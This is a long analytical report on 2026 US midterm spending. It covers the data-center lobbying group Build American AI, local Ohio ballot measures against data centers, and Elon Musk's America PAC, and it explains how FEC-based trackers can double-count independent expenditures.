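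The evidence on power bills concerns the Data Center Coalition's ads, some of which say that "across the nation, data centers are paying their own energy costs". Mike Jacobs, an energy analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an environmental advocacy nonprofit, told Moore that the cost of building new power plants is "distinctly not being covered in most situations that have been brought to regulators". He added that some transmission line agreements clearly pass costs on to all consumers.

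Build American AI instead said that companies *should* pay for what they consume, and pointed to Abbott's policy as a way to make them. Jacobs's evidence supports the case for such a rule, but it also shows that households could not yet rely on the arrangement the campaign described, despite the companies' pledges.

### Public opinion before the campaign

The campaign began when opposition to data centers was rising fast. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, published in August, reported that 61 percent of US adults opposed new data centers in their area, up from 49 percent in a survey in February and March. The center, part of the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,320 adult citizens between 16 June and 19 July, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. The results describe national opinion before Build American AI's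 announcement and do not measure the three states separately.

About 44 percent of respondents were strongly opposed, and 14 percent were in favor, down from 21 percent. A quarter took neither side and were probably the easiest for the campaign to win over.

| Group | Opposed to new data centers in their area |
|---|---|
| All adults | 61% |
| Democrats | 69% |
| Republicans | 54% |
| Independents | 53% |
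| Under 30 | 70% |
| 65 and older | 57% |

The share of people who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years was 42 percent in the spring survey and 39 percent in the summer, a difference too small to be meaningful. So the rise in opposition was to the data centers themselves rather than to AI in general. People who used AI often were more hopeful about its effect on the country, but 60 percent of them still opposed a data center nearby, compared with 64 percent of people who never used it. This weakens the argument that people should welcome data centers because they depend on the services inside them.

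The group's ads often promised jobs and victory over China, but the survey also found that respondents mostly expected AI to hurt the US in both areas. When the center asked whether AI would have a positive or negative impact in 13 areas, negative answers outnumbered positive ones by 46 percentage points on jobs and by 38 points on US competition with China. These questions concerned AI in general, so they do not test the claim that building a data center creates work.

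In August, Believe in Wisconsin PAC spent $634,795 to air an ad promising that David Crowley, the Democratic nominee for governor, would "stop AI data centers from making your energy bills skyrocket". MPR News (2026) reported similar ads for Ty Masterson, a Republican in Kansas. Build American AI therefore had to compete in two of its three states with candidate ads that linked data centers to higher bills. The ads for Masterson ran even though the president, also a Republican, was urging people to "let Data Reign".

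### The critics and the group's reply

Critics accused the group of presenting an industry's interests as a popular cause. Transformer objected to the word "grassroots" for a mailing list built mainly with paid ads. Many of the people on the list were real, but entering their details on a web page showed little commitment. Some had responded to ads saying "Congress must act now", which could easily sound like a call for strict regulation, but a template letter on the group's website asked legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations". Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival Public First Action, called the supporter list "vaporware", a term for a product that is advertised but never delivered.

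Carson has an interest in saying so, and Transformer pointed out that his side also spins its message. Public First Action describes its work as a fight against "Big Tech", although the only donor it had disclosed at the time was Anthropic, then valued at $380 billion.

In its September report on the industry, Campaign Legal Center complained more broadly that when a few companies and investors dominate the debate about their own regulation, they drown out everyone else. That does not seem to have happened with data centers, at least. Public opposition grew while the industry was already advertising, and candidates in both parties adopted it.

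Build American AI replied that its opponents were the ones distorting the debate. In a statement to Bloomberg, which Wilkins quotes, it said that the stakes were too high to allow "the loudest and most extreme voices to dictate America's future". It added that turning away investment would lead to job losses and weaken communities. On social media, it blamed "foreign adversaries", chiefly China, for what it called "data center panic". In one post, it said that networks aligned with China had helped fuel campaigns that stalled $23.6 billion of projects in 14 states.

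That figure came from a report that blamed a small left-wing organization in California for using protests to obstruct the projects. Ecarma calls the report dubious. Even if the organization helped arrange some protests, it could hardly account for the views of three in five Americans, including most Republicans. The phrase "most extreme voices" also doesn't fit well with the Annenberg survey, in which only a small minority supported a new data center in their area.

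### Building the Future and the campaign in October

Alongside the campaign, Build American AI announced a new super PAC, Building the Future, to support state and federal candidates who shared its agenda and oppose those who did not. Curi calls it "a 527", using the term in its broad sense. At the time, the group said it was focusing on issues rather than particular races.

That changed within seven weeks. Building the Future began running ads in mid-October, according to Citation Needed. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists $2.51 million in independent expenditures by the group, all in support of Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina. The figure dates from 1 December, but it is a fair guide to the total by election day, 3 November, because spending to help a candidate would have come before the vote. The $2.51 million was probably about half of the $4.8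 million the whole network spent on Graham.

The super PAC therefore spent nothing on federal candidates in Kansas, Ohio or Wisconsin, even in Ohio's close Senate race, where data centers were a prominent issue. FEC filings do not cover races for governor or state legislature, so they do not show whether it helped state candidates there. The super PAC had reported raising no money by 30 September, so it either received its money in the last weeks of the campaign or bought the ads on credit.

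Much less is on record about the nonprofit's October advertising, because its issue ads do not appear in FEC filings. *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026), published on 31 October, three days before the vote, puts total spending on midterm ads about data centers at $173 million. That total covers all groups and is not limited to October. If Build American AI had spent its entire $50 million on ads by then, which is unlikely for a group preparing for the 2027 legislative sessions, it would still have accounted for less than a third of the total.

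## The data center disputes and elections in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin

Otterbein and Thompson report that almost all of the ads about data centers in the fall of 2026 were negative. AdImpact, a firm that tracks political ads, found that Democrats paid for $140 million of the $173 million spent on them, Republicans for $28 million and independents for $5 million. More than half of the money, about $95 million, went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania.

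AdImpact said it could not identify any commercial that made an openly positive case for data centers. But Build American AI had been running such commercials since early September. In *Revealed*, an analysis for the climate news site DeSmog, Donnelly and Takver (2026) counted ad orders of at least $2.5 million in Ohio, $1.5 million in Wisconsin and $1.1 million in Kansas up to 24 October. The group confirmed it was spending more than $5 million in the three states. AdImpact's total therefore probably leaves out issue ads that name no candidate. If it included them, Build American AI's share would be about 3 percent.

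### Ohio's 21 local measures

Ohio had 80 operating data centers and 140 more planned, according to figures from the research firm Cleanview cited by Otterbein and Thompson. It also had at least 125 local moratoriums on new data centers. On 3 November, 18 Ohio communities voted on 21 data center measures, more than half of the 41 on ballots nationwide, according to *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026). Opponents of data centers won on all 21 measures, according to *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio* in The Highland County Press.

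The table gives seven of the results.

| Community | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trenton | Ban large data centers | Passed, 80% to 20% |
| Piqua | Ban data centers within the city | Passed, about 2 to 1 |
| Sunbury | Ban data centers that use 25 megawatts or more | Passed |
| Pataskala | Ban large data centers | Passed |
| Ashville | Block a campus already under construction | Passed |
| Perry | Set conditions for data centers that want tax breaks | Passed, more than 87% in favor |
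| Wilmington | Uphold the rezoning of four sites for a data center | Rejected, about 80% against each |

Nine communities modeled their measures on a constitutional amendment proposed by Conserve Ohio, a grassroots group. The amendment would prohibit any data center with a peak load above 25 megawatts, roughly the average electricity use of 20,000 homes. That would rule out the large "hyperscale" sites that AI companies want but allow smaller ones.

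Amazon had projects at stake in two of the towns. Trenton's organizers hoped to keep out an 18-building campus planned by Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud computing business. Their ban probably won't affect a four-building Amazon campus already under construction nearby. Sunbury's measure was a response to another possible Amazon project, and it was unclear after the vote whether it would go ahead.

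The dispute in Upper Sandusky, a city of fewer than 7,000 people, began in June, when Smartland Energy proposed a 150-megawatt gas power plant that would sell electricity directly to a data center on a neighboring 100-acre site. Another company would build and run the data center, at a cost of nearly $1 billion. At full output, the plant could supply six times the 25-megawatt limit.

A dedicated power plant should reduce the risk that other customers pay for the data center's electricity, but it does not prevent the loss of farmland. Angela Huffman, who farms about 10 miles from the site and leads the watchdog group Farm Action, said the group had taken up the issue because of that loss. Voters in Upper Sandusky backed restrictions, and Monroe and Sprigg townships passed zoning limits to preserve agricultural land.

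Piqua's voters also recalled the mayor, the vice-mayor and a third commissioner for approving a data center for Meta a year earlier. The recall may be a stronger warning than the ban to local politicians elsewhere in Ohio, because it shows that they could lose office for approving a developer's project.

Perry's measure was closest to the policy Build American AI said it wanted. It allows data centers but requires those that accept tax breaks to limit noise and take out a bond, a kind of insurance policy, to back their promises of local tax revenue. Its margin was larger than those of the bans in Trenton and Piqua. But Perry's voters could not choose between these conditions and a ban, so the result doesn't show whether they would welcome a data center that met the conditions.

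Many of the 18 communities voted because a particular project had already caused a fight, so they are not a fair sample of Ohio. But a statewide survey of 1,650 adults by Ohio Northern University and SurveyUSA also found strong opposition to both data center expansion and tax breaks.

In one of its Ohio ads, Build American AI claimed that data centers had brought the state more than $40 billion in investment and over 95,000 jobs. Rogelberg cited state data showing up to $40 billion in planned AI infrastructure investment by 2030. If the two figures refer to the same projects, the ad counted money that companies had not yet spent. Statewide totals were also of limited use to a voter in Trenton or Piqua, who had to decide about one site.

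### Ohio's Senate race

Data centers were also an issue in the Ohio Senate race between Senator Jon Husted, a Republican, and Sherrod Brown, a Democrat and former three-term senator. Governor Mike DeWine had appointed Husted to the seat after J.D. Vance became vice president. In July, six weeks before Build American AI announced its campaign, Brown released two ads to win over voters opposed to data centers (Parks, 2026, *Sherrod Brown aims to court anti-data center voters*).

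Democrats spent nearly $28 million on data center ads across all of Ohio's races, while Republicans spent nothing. Build American AI spent $2.5 million, less than a tenth of the Democratic total, on ads that did not endorse Husted or Brown.

Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) puts advertising in the Ohio Senate race at $211 million from 28 September to 25 October. About $127 million of that supported Husted, whose allies included America PAC. Husted's side could easily have afforded to answer Brown on data centers but chose to spend its money on other subjects. That left the public defense of data centers largely to the industry's own groups.

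### Wisconsin's race for governor

Wisconsin had no Senate race in 2026, so its main statewide contest was for governor. In the Democratic primary in August, David Crowley narrowly beat Francesca Hong, a democratic socialist, according to KATC's *Moderate Democrat David Crowley defeats progressive rival in Wisconsin governor primary* (2026). Build American AI's ads began after Hong had lost, so their viewers were choosing between Crowley, a moderate, and Tom Tiffany, a Republican backed by President Trump.

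The Believe in Wisconsin PAC had already made energy bills part of Crowley's campaign with an August ad that promised to keep them down. The promise came from this outside group, not from Crowley himself, and it does not conflict with Build American AI's stated position on who should pay. A candidate could agree with both and still leave open how many data centers Wisconsin should have.

Tiffany conceded to David Crowley on election night, according to MPR News' *Democrat David Crowley declares victory in Wisconsin governor's race over Trump ally* (2026). Crowley will be the state's first Black governor. Democrats also won full control of the state government, according to Wisconsin Watch's *Live results* (2026), so they can pass a data center law in 2027 without Republican votes. An industry campaign aimed at Wisconsin's lawmakers now has to persuade Democrats, whose party paid for most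 of the country's ads against data centers.

### Kansas's races for senator and governor

In Kansas, the debate over a moratorium in the Republican and Democratic primaries for governor gave both parties reason to distance themselves from the industry. Ads for Ty Masterson, a Republican, had also raised the issue of power bills, while Republicans in Ohio bought no data center ads.

Advertisers spent $12 million on the Kansas Senate race in the two weeks to 11 October and $34 million in the next two. About 58 percent of the later spending supported Adam Hamilton, the Democrat running against Senator Roger Marshall. Travis Ridout, co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, said the Senate battleground was moving "into redder territory". The project's totals cover ads on every subject, so they don't show how much of the increase had to do with data centers or AI.

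Build American AI's $1.1 million was small by comparison and was spread over about seven weeks. A Kansan watching television in late October was far more likely to see an ad about Marshall or Hamilton than one about the benefits of data centers.

### Tomorrow Together and the Democratic ads

On 23 October, Tomorrow Together, a Democratic super PAC that favors AI regulation, announced $2.5 million in ads against Husted in Ohio and Marshall in Kansas (Gold, 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*). Even if the group had spent all of it in Ohio, it would have been a small part of the state's Senate advertising, which passed $111 million in the second half of October alone. The same money could have gone further in Kansas.

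Rob Flaherty, who ran digital strategy for President Biden, and Karthik Ganapathy, a former communications director for Senator Bernie Sanders, launched the group in September. Neither Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026) nor ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) names the group's donors. The super PAC must name them in its FEC filings, though it did not have to report gifts from the last weeks of the campaign until December.

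The group had begun with a $4 million campaign against four House Republicans in close races, including Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin. All four had supported the failed 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI, a policy that Leading the Future's network wants Congress to adopt in some form. Some ads warned that chatbots could "groom" and "manipulate" children, and attacked the Republicans for trying to block state safety laws. Others connected the same votes to data centers, job losses and "the end of the world". They ended with the line "Lining their pockets, emptying yours."

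These House ads covered much more than data centers. The founders' reason was that, in the group's own polling, bans on state AI rules were even more unpopular than data center construction. Ganapathy called it "an 80-20 issue". The group has an interest in that finding, but it fits with Republican candidates' reluctance to defend the industry. Flaherty was more cautious about the effect of the campaign, which he called "as much an experiment as it is an ad buy."

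The House and Senate campaigns add up to $6.5 million, the amount ABC News says Tomorrow Together spent in the midterms. That was somewhat more than Build American AI's confirmed spending in the three states, but it was spread across races in at least six states.

Many Democratic candidates were making similar arguments. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democratic ads used what it calls "tech accountability" messages. It found only two Democratic ads from 2020 to 2024 that mentioned Big Tech. It argues that the messages' use by more than 130 campaigns is evidence that they work, because campaigns test messages carefully before paying to broadcast them.

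It is better evidence of what Democratic strategists believed than of how the ads affected voters, because campaigns can copy one another and a message that does well in testing may not change votes. The authors also write as participants, warning Democrats not to "squander our victory" by going easy on the industry. They cite estimates that the ads in their count cost $60 million, much less than the $140 million that AdImpact attributes to Democrats for ads about data centers alone. Their count leaves out some ads that connected Big Tech with the cost of living, which may explain part of the difference.

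### Plans for 2027

After the local votes in Ohio, Conserve Ohio, an opponent of Build American AI, urged its supporters to press lawmakers for a 12-month moratorium on all data center development before the end of 2026. The group did not want to wait for the 2027 legislative session.

Keith Durkin, a sociologist at Ohio Northern University, told Rogelberg that strong turnout against data center expansion would signal to legislatures that they should concentrate on "ratepayer protections, transparency, and grid safeguards". Unlike a moratorium, such laws would let construction continue, and Build American AI could accept at least the ratepayer protections.

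Conserve Ohio had hoped to put a constitutional amendment limiting data centers to 25 megawatts before voters in November 2026, but it failed to collect the 413,000 valid signatures required, according to The Vindicator's *Voter issue on banning data centers in Ohio falls short of signatures* (2026). News and Sentinel's *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers* (2026) reported that the group is now aiming for the 2027 ballot. If the amendment qualifies, the industry will need to win over voters across the state, and if it passes, lawmakers will not be able to repeal it with an ordinary law.

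High turnout in November made the amendment harder to get on the ballot, according to Kasler (2026) in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*. Ohio requires signatures equal to 10 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor. The 413,000 figure was based on the 2022 election, and turnout in 2026 set a record, so Conserve Ohio will need more signatures than that.

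## America PAC's return for the midterms

America PAC, the super PAC that Elon Musk created in 2024 to help elect Donald Trump, was one of Senator Jon Husted's allies in Ohio. It operates from Austin, Texas, and Musk supplies nearly all of its money. According to its year-end report to the FEC, it received $48.2 million in contributions in 2025, all but $7,812 of it from Musk. Chris Young, Musk's top political adviser, runs the group and signs its reports as treasurer.

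### From the 2024 campaign to the break with Trump

America PAC spent more than $260 million to help Trump win in 2024, according to Axios' *Musk plans massive push for GOP in midterms*. The PAC specialized in canvassing and says it knocked on more than 10 million doors in over half a dozen swing states. After the election, Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting task force.

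The super PAC's next big contest was the April 2025 election for a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court. Musk gave the PAC at least $14.7 million in cash between 18 February and 25 March, a week before the vote, but the conservative candidate, Brad Schimel, lost.

The cost of the Wisconsin effort is hard to determine. America PAC's mid-year report lists $47.4 million in total spending for January to June 2025. Only $87,134 of that went to independent expenditures, which cover federal races and so exclude state court elections. The Wisconsin ads probably fall under "other disbursements", which totaled $12.7 million. The PAC may have recorded other Wisconsin costs in its $34.6 million of operating expenses.

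More than half of Musk's 2025 contributions, $29.1 million, went through a company called United States of America Inc. The company paid some of the PAC's bills, including travel, subscriptions and "petition incentives", which are payments to people who sign petitions. The filings list these contributions under both the company and Musk but count them only once. Leading the Future's filings treat the money from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders the same way.

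In May 2025 Musk said he would do "a lot less" political spending, adding, "I think I've done enough." A month later he fell out with Trump over the cost of the president's domestic policy bill and talked about starting a third party.

America PAC did very little for the rest of the year. It raised $2.9 million from July to December, all but $68.50 of it from Musk, and reported no spending for or against federal candidates. It ended 2025 with $275,108 in cash. It missed the deadline for its year-end report, which it filed on 18 February 2026, a day after the Federal Election Commission (2026) wrote to Young about it. The PAC's next report, for the first quarter of 2026, was 12 pages long, compared with 78 for the first half of 2025.

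Musk and Trump had largely made up by the autumn of 2025, according to *'I've done enough'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Musk soon began giving to Republicans again, including $10 million to a super PAC to help Nate Morris, a Senate candidate in Kentucky. Axios describes this as a check to Morris, but federal law does not allow a gift of that size to a candidate. Morris later dropped out to join the Trump administration.

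### The plan to raise Republican turnout

Axios reported on 29 July 2026 that Musk was reviving America PAC for the midterms. The group would concentrate on turnout, using canvassers, digital ads and direct mail to reach conservatives, including people who tend to vote only in presidential years. Other Republican groups could then put their money into television. Musk's representatives would not tell Axios how much he planned to spend.

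The plan suited the political situation because Trump's low approval ratings, particularly on the economy and the war with Iran, made it hard to win over undecided voters. People who had voted for Trump in 2024 but might stay home in November were a more promising audience. America PAC had experience reaching them, and James Blair, Trump's senior political adviser, called the group an "essential partner" in the 2024 turnout effort.

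Axios wrote that America PAC would coordinate with the rest of the Republican "ecosystem". The law allows outside groups to coordinate with one another, but America PAC could not plan its digital ads or mass mailings with candidates.

A group with links to America PAC was already contacting voters before the plan became public. Ready to Register, which described itself as nonpolitical, had sent official-looking mail with faulty registration instructions, and state election officials had warned voters about it by early July. *‘Nonpolitical’ Voter Registration Group Gave $1.5 Million to GOP Super PAC* (Moore, 2026) reports that Ready to Register's sign-up page carried the notice "paid for by America PAC". People who signed up agreed to receive emails, calls and texts from Musk's PAC.

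On 21 October, Ready to Register made its first federal political contribution, giving $1.5 million to Conservative Americans PAC, a Republican super PAC. The gift would not appear in America PAC's spending totals because a separate organization made it, so those totals may leave out part of the wider operation.

### Registration ads and the first filing

America PAC launched digital ads in August in Maine, Michigan and New Hampshire, which all had competitive Senate races. NBC News, quoted by the news digest Political Wire, found in Meta's records that the ads targeted specific lists of people and urged them to register to vote. Some simply reminded viewers that their state's race could decide control of the Senate. NBC called the ads the group's first significant advertising since the Wisconsin court race.

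America PAC's first filing on candidate spending, on 2 September, listed 44 payments worth $800,475.74, according to Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk’s America PAC enters the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). CNN's *Elon Musk’s super PAC starts spending to help GOP in midterms* (2026) reported that the money covered printing costs, which suggests mail or leaflets for canvassers. The filing probably omitted the registration ads because an ad that only asks people to register does not support or oppose a candidate.

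The payments dated mostly from the last two weeks of August, and more than $700,000 went to Senate races. Martinez, in *Elon Musk’s super PAC dumped $800K Into battleground races in August*, gives the main sums:

| Race | Candidate America PAC supported | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Senate | Ken Paxton | over $247,000 |
| Maine Senate | Susan Collins | $170,000 |
| Ohio Senate | Jon Husted | $105,000 |
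| Three Pennsylvania House seats | Scott Perry, Ryan Mackenzie and Rob Bresnahan | $37,500 |
| New Jersey House seat | Tom Kean Jr. | $11,000 |

Smaller sums went to Senate races in New Hampshire, Iowa, Alaska and Michigan, and to House races in New York, Wisconsin and Florida. About half of the Texas money, $123,000, was spent on material against Paxton's Democratic opponent, James Talarico. Paxton, the state's attorney general, was already the largest beneficiary, and Talarico was far ahead of him in television advertising at the time.

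These sums were small for a group of America PAC's size. *The New York Times* had reported in July that Musk had authorized up to $120 million for a field program, Martinez notes, and the first filing came to less than 1 percent of that. But printing is an early cost of such a program, and canvassers' wages come later.

### Growth to election day

America PAC's spending rose quickly in September and October. The table combines the group's 2025 reports with the FEC's summary of its finances up to 14 October 2026, as given in EconoTimes' *Musk’s $446 Million Midterm Contributions Put Super PAC Power in Focus* (2026). The 2026 figures are the summary's totals minus the 2025 amounts.

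| Period | Contributions received | Total spent |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | $45.3 million | $47.4 million |
| July–December 2025 | $2.9 million | $2.8 million |
| 1 January–14 October 2026 | $167.8 million | $121.5 million |

Musk gave the PAC $76 million between July and early October, according to the Associated Press's *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026). That figure came out just before a filing deadline, so it probably covers gifts up to 30 September, the end of the reporting period. If so, the remaining $92 million of the 2026 money arrived before July or in the first two weeks of October.

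Most of the money probably came in October. The PAC was dormant until the summer, and in early September CNN put Musk's gifts to it at just over $50 million, which seems to include the $48.2 million from 2025. America PAC therefore appears to have received more in those two weeks of October than in the entire previous quarter.

Musk gave another $37.8 million in two payments before the election and $3.1 million in in-kind contributions just after it. The PAC then refunded him $20 million, about half of what he had paid in during the final weeks. CNBC reported these figures from the post-election filings of early December, and Porter (2026) relayed them in *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk's Election Failure Revealed*.

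America PAC had $46.5 million in cash on 14 October. Adding Musk's last payments and subtracting the refunded money left it about $64 million to spend. Even if it used all of that and the in-kind gifts, its 2026 spending would total about $190 million, well below the $260 million it spent in 2024. Musk's midterm giving exceeded his 2024 total because he gave so much to other groups.

It is harder to tell how America PAC divided the money among digital ads, mail, texts and canvassing. The totals in the table also include salaries and other running costs. According to the passage quoted in Political Wire's *Tracker Reveals Elon Musk’s Midterm Spending* (2026), WIRED's daily tracker uses the PAC's FEC filings, which list its payments "for ads, mailers, and texts".

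The $120 million for the field program was an upper limit, and it almost equals everything the PAC had spent in 2026 by mid-October. The PAC was also buying ads and mail, so it is unlikely to have spent the full $120 million on the field program by then. Its spending grew most clearly in the Texas Senate race, from about $250,000 in the first filing to about $61 million by late October, according to figures from *The Guardian* that EconoTimes cites.

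### What the $446 million includes

On election day, Ecarma reported in the newsletter Oligarch Watch that Musk had contributed $446 million to the midterm effort. The figure matches counts by *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post*, which used FEC filings to add up Musk's contributions to all Republican-aligned groups. Less than half of the money went to America PAC.

*The New York Times* counted $474 million by searching state records and IRS filings as well as those of the FEC. Stanciuc gives its breakdown:

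| Recipient | Musk's gifts since January 2025 |
|---|---|
| America PAC | about $216 million |
| Senate Leadership Fund | $168 million |
| Congressional Leadership Fund | $30 million |
| Other Republican groups and candidates | about $44 million |
| State efforts in Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin | about $16 million |

The Senate Leadership Fund and the Congressional Leadership Fund are the main super PACs for Senate and House Republicans, respectively. Musk gave the Senate group $158 million in September alone, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk donates over $150 million to Senate GOP group*, and almost all of his money to that group effectively went to support Paxton. America PAC had left television to other Republican groups, but Musk also became one of their biggest funders.

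The $446 million figure was accurate for federal gifts up to 14 October, but it differs from Musk's midterm spending. The count begins in January 2025, so it includes the $48.2 million that America PAC received that year and spent almost entirely before 2026, some of it on the Wisconsin court race. It leaves out gifts from the last weeks of the campaign, gifts that appear only in state or IRS records, and any money Musk gave to nonprofits that do not name their donors. The *Times* reported that he had made such donations during the cycle and called its own total almost certainly too low.

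The post-election filings added $40.9 million. Bloomberg's new total was $486 million, according to Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026), while CNBC's was $515 million. The totals seem to differ because they started from different counts. Adding the new money to $446 million gives about $487 million, and adding it to $474 million gives $515 million. The $28 million difference between the starting counts is probably the money in state and IRS records.

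Both totals appear to include the $20 million that was refunded. Without it, Musk's disclosed gifts come to about $466 million in federal filings, or about $495 million with the other records. Reports that he spent more than half a billion dollars therefore slightly overstate his known gifts, but they could be right if his undisclosed donations were large enough.

Adding donations to a super PAC and the super PAC's spending together can also count the same money behind a candidate twice. If Musk gives $10 million to a super PAC that spends it on ads for Paxton, FEC records will show both the gift and the ad spending, but the total supporting Paxton is still $10 million.

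### Musk's reasons and his interest in AI

Musk kept a lower profile than in 2024, when he appeared at Trump's rallies, and most of the public explanation came from America PAC's spokesperson, Andrew Romeo. In July, Romeo said the Republican Party's operation was in a strong position to "retain control of Congress". In October, he said the money had given Republicans "a fighting chance to defy history", a reference to the president's party usually losing seats in midterms. A source familiar with the PAC's plans told CNN that the group wanted to protect both Republican majorities and win some Democratic House seats.

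Musk also had a personal reason to want Republicans to keep Congress. Before the vote, Trump said he would protect Musk if Democrats investigated him. After winning both chambers, Democrats promised to examine Musk's businesses and his ties to Trump, according to Porter. At a *New York Times* event after the election, Musk said he felt "pretty foolish" about how much he had spent, but that the result might have been much worse without it.

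Musk's businesses include xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, which is now part of SpaceX. xAI builds large data centers and has signed Trump's pledge to pay for the power they need. Laws on data centers, electricity and AI safety would affect Musk directly, much as they affect the donors to Leading the Future. But he is not a natural ally of that group. He helped found OpenAI and later sued it, along with Greg Brockman, a donor to Leading the Future. In 2024 he also supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that much of the industry opposed.

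The reports by Axios, CNN, the Associated Press and Martinez on America PAC's plans and early spending do not mention AI policy as a reason for its choices. The PAC supported some candidates whose races involved AI. Husted's Democratic opponent ran ads against data centers, and Representative Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin, whom the PAC supported with about $10,000 in spending according to the first filing, had backed the attempt to stop states from regulating AI. But both men were in competitive races, so a group trying to keep Republican majorities had reason to help them whatever their views on AI.

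## WIRED's daily tracker and how ad spending is counted

In early October 2026, the technology magazine WIRED published a tracker of America PAC's spending in the midterms. It updates daily and covers both individual races and Musk's overall influence on the election. According to a description Political Wire quoted on 7 October, the tracker draws on the PAC's FEC filings, which the agency processes every day and which list payments for ads, mailers and texts.

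The tracker covers only America PAC, not Build American AI, the other super PACs that Musk funded or midterm advertising in general. Its total should therefore be lower than the figures for Musk's overall political spending. *How Elon Musk Learned to Love Political Spending Again* (De Guzman, 2026) put that spending at about $366 million for the cycle by 13 October, $276 million of it since July.

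A second tracker, Guardrails Action's *Musk Money Watch*, uses the same filings. Guardrails Action is an advocacy group and its site is openly hostile to Musk, but the site explains its method well enough that readers can check the numbers. Each time someone opens the page, it loads America PAC's 24-hour and 48-hour reports from the FEC's public database and keeps only the latest version of each. It also loads reports that FEC staff have not yet processed, so a payment can appear on the tracker before it appears in the agency's processed data.

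### One payment in Maine

At 9:44 p.m. on 5 October, the PAC filed a 46-page report with two payments on most pages. One entry in America PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) concerns the House race in Maine's 2nd District:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Payee | IMGE LLC, Washington, D.C. |
| Purpose | Digital media |
| Amount | $41,204.11 |
| Date of payment or obligation | 5 October 2026 |
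| Date the ad first reached the public | 5 October 2026 |
| Candidate | Matt Dunlap |
| Running total | $339,482.06 |
| Transaction number | SE24.1831 |

The form also has a "support" box and an "oppose" box. Dunlap is a Democrat and America PAC was working to elect Republicans, so the payment was almost certainly for ads against him. The form names only one candidate per payment, so without the support/oppose label, a program adding up the entries could count the $41,204.11 spent attacking Dunlap as money spent helping him.

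The running total is the amount America PAC had spent so far that year on the general election in the district, for or against any candidate, not only Dunlap. It includes payments listed later in the same report. For example, the report lists three payments concerning David Valadao, a Republican congressman from California, of $28,001.36, $8,565.00 and $28,001.36, and all three show a running total of $264,407.87. Adding the three totals would give more than $793,000 for Valadao's race, three times the true figure.

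*Musk Money Watch* uses the running total from the latest entry for each race, so after the Maine entry was reported, it would have shown about $339,000 for the state's 2nd District. Its "To elect" column lists only the candidates America PAC supported, so the money for ads against Dunlap counts toward a row that names his opponent.

The other way is to add up the individual payments, which allows support to be separated from opposition. A tracker that does this would add $41,204.11 to the amount spent against Dunlap. Figures for a single target, such as the more than $9.4 million that America PAC had spent against James Talarico by October, depend on adding up payments this way and on the payments being labeled correctly.

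Neither method reveals much about the ad. "Digital media" could mean video on YouTube, banners on news sites or posts on Facebook. The entry doesn't include the ad's wording, the number of people who saw it or the share of the money that IMGE kept as a fee.

### How trackers count money twice

When a committee corrects a report, it files an amended version, and the original stays in the FEC's records. If America PAC amended the 5 October report to fix a different entry, the Dunlap payment would appear in both versions. A program that added both together would count $82,408.22 instead of $41,204.11. *Musk Money Watch* avoids this double counting by using only the latest version.

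Removing every apparent duplicate can undercount spending. The two Valadao payments of $28,001.36 have the same payee, purpose and dates, and differ only in their transaction numbers. They may be for two mailings of the same size, in which case deleting one would omit a real payment, or the PAC may have entered one mailing twice, in which case keeping both would repeat the filing error.

Split payments cause a different problem. A mailer can praise one candidate and attack the other, and the committee then divides the cost between them. AFP Action's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) has an example from New Hampshire's Senate race. AFP Action, a conservative super PAC, reported two payments to the same company for producing a mailer on 24 June:

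| Candidate named | Amount | Running total for the race |
|---|---|---|
| John E. Sununu (Republican) | $16,640.52 | $2,442,084.91 |
| Chris Pappas (Democrat) | $16,640.51 | $2,442,084.91 |

The one-cent difference suggests that AFP Action halved a single bill of $33,281.03. The two amounts can be added together, but adding the running totals would count the same $2.4 million twice. A table that assigned one total to Sununu and the other to Pappas would show nearly $4.9 million for the race.

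America PAC has split costs this way since its first campaign. Its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2024) lists the cost of a mailing in Alaska's House race as two entries of $22,059.59 each, one naming the Republican Nick Begich and the other naming the Democrat Mary Peltola.

The PAC's first report of 2026 probably did the same in Texas, where the Washington Examiner found about $123,000 for Ken Paxton and an equal sum against Talarico. Martinez's figure of $247,000 for the race already includes the sum against Talarico, so adding it again would count it twice and give about $370,000.

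Trackers can also confuse committees with similar names. America PAC (FEC number C00879510) is separate from the American Political Action Committee, which also bought ads in the Maine and Texas Senate races. The American Political Action Committee's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) lists $7,500 for a television ad about Graham Platner in Maine and $7,500 for one about Talarico in Texas. Both entries show a running total of $15,000. Unless the group had spent another $7,500 in each state, it seems to have combined the two races, and a tracker that added up the running totals would report twice what the group spent.

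### Payments and donations

Some coverage confused payments to suppliers with gifts to candidates. After America PAC's first report, *Elon Musk wades into Maine's Senate race* (Davis, 2026) stated that the consulting firm Red Maverick Media had received four "donations" for the race, worth just over $170,000. Senator Susan Collins used the same word when reporters asked her about the money, saying, "I wasn't aware of that donation."

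America PAC bought campaign services from Red Maverick, so the money was not a donation to the firm or to Collins. *AI PAC Independent Expenditures*, an online tracker of the AI networks, includes a note that the groups it follows "are not donating to candidates".

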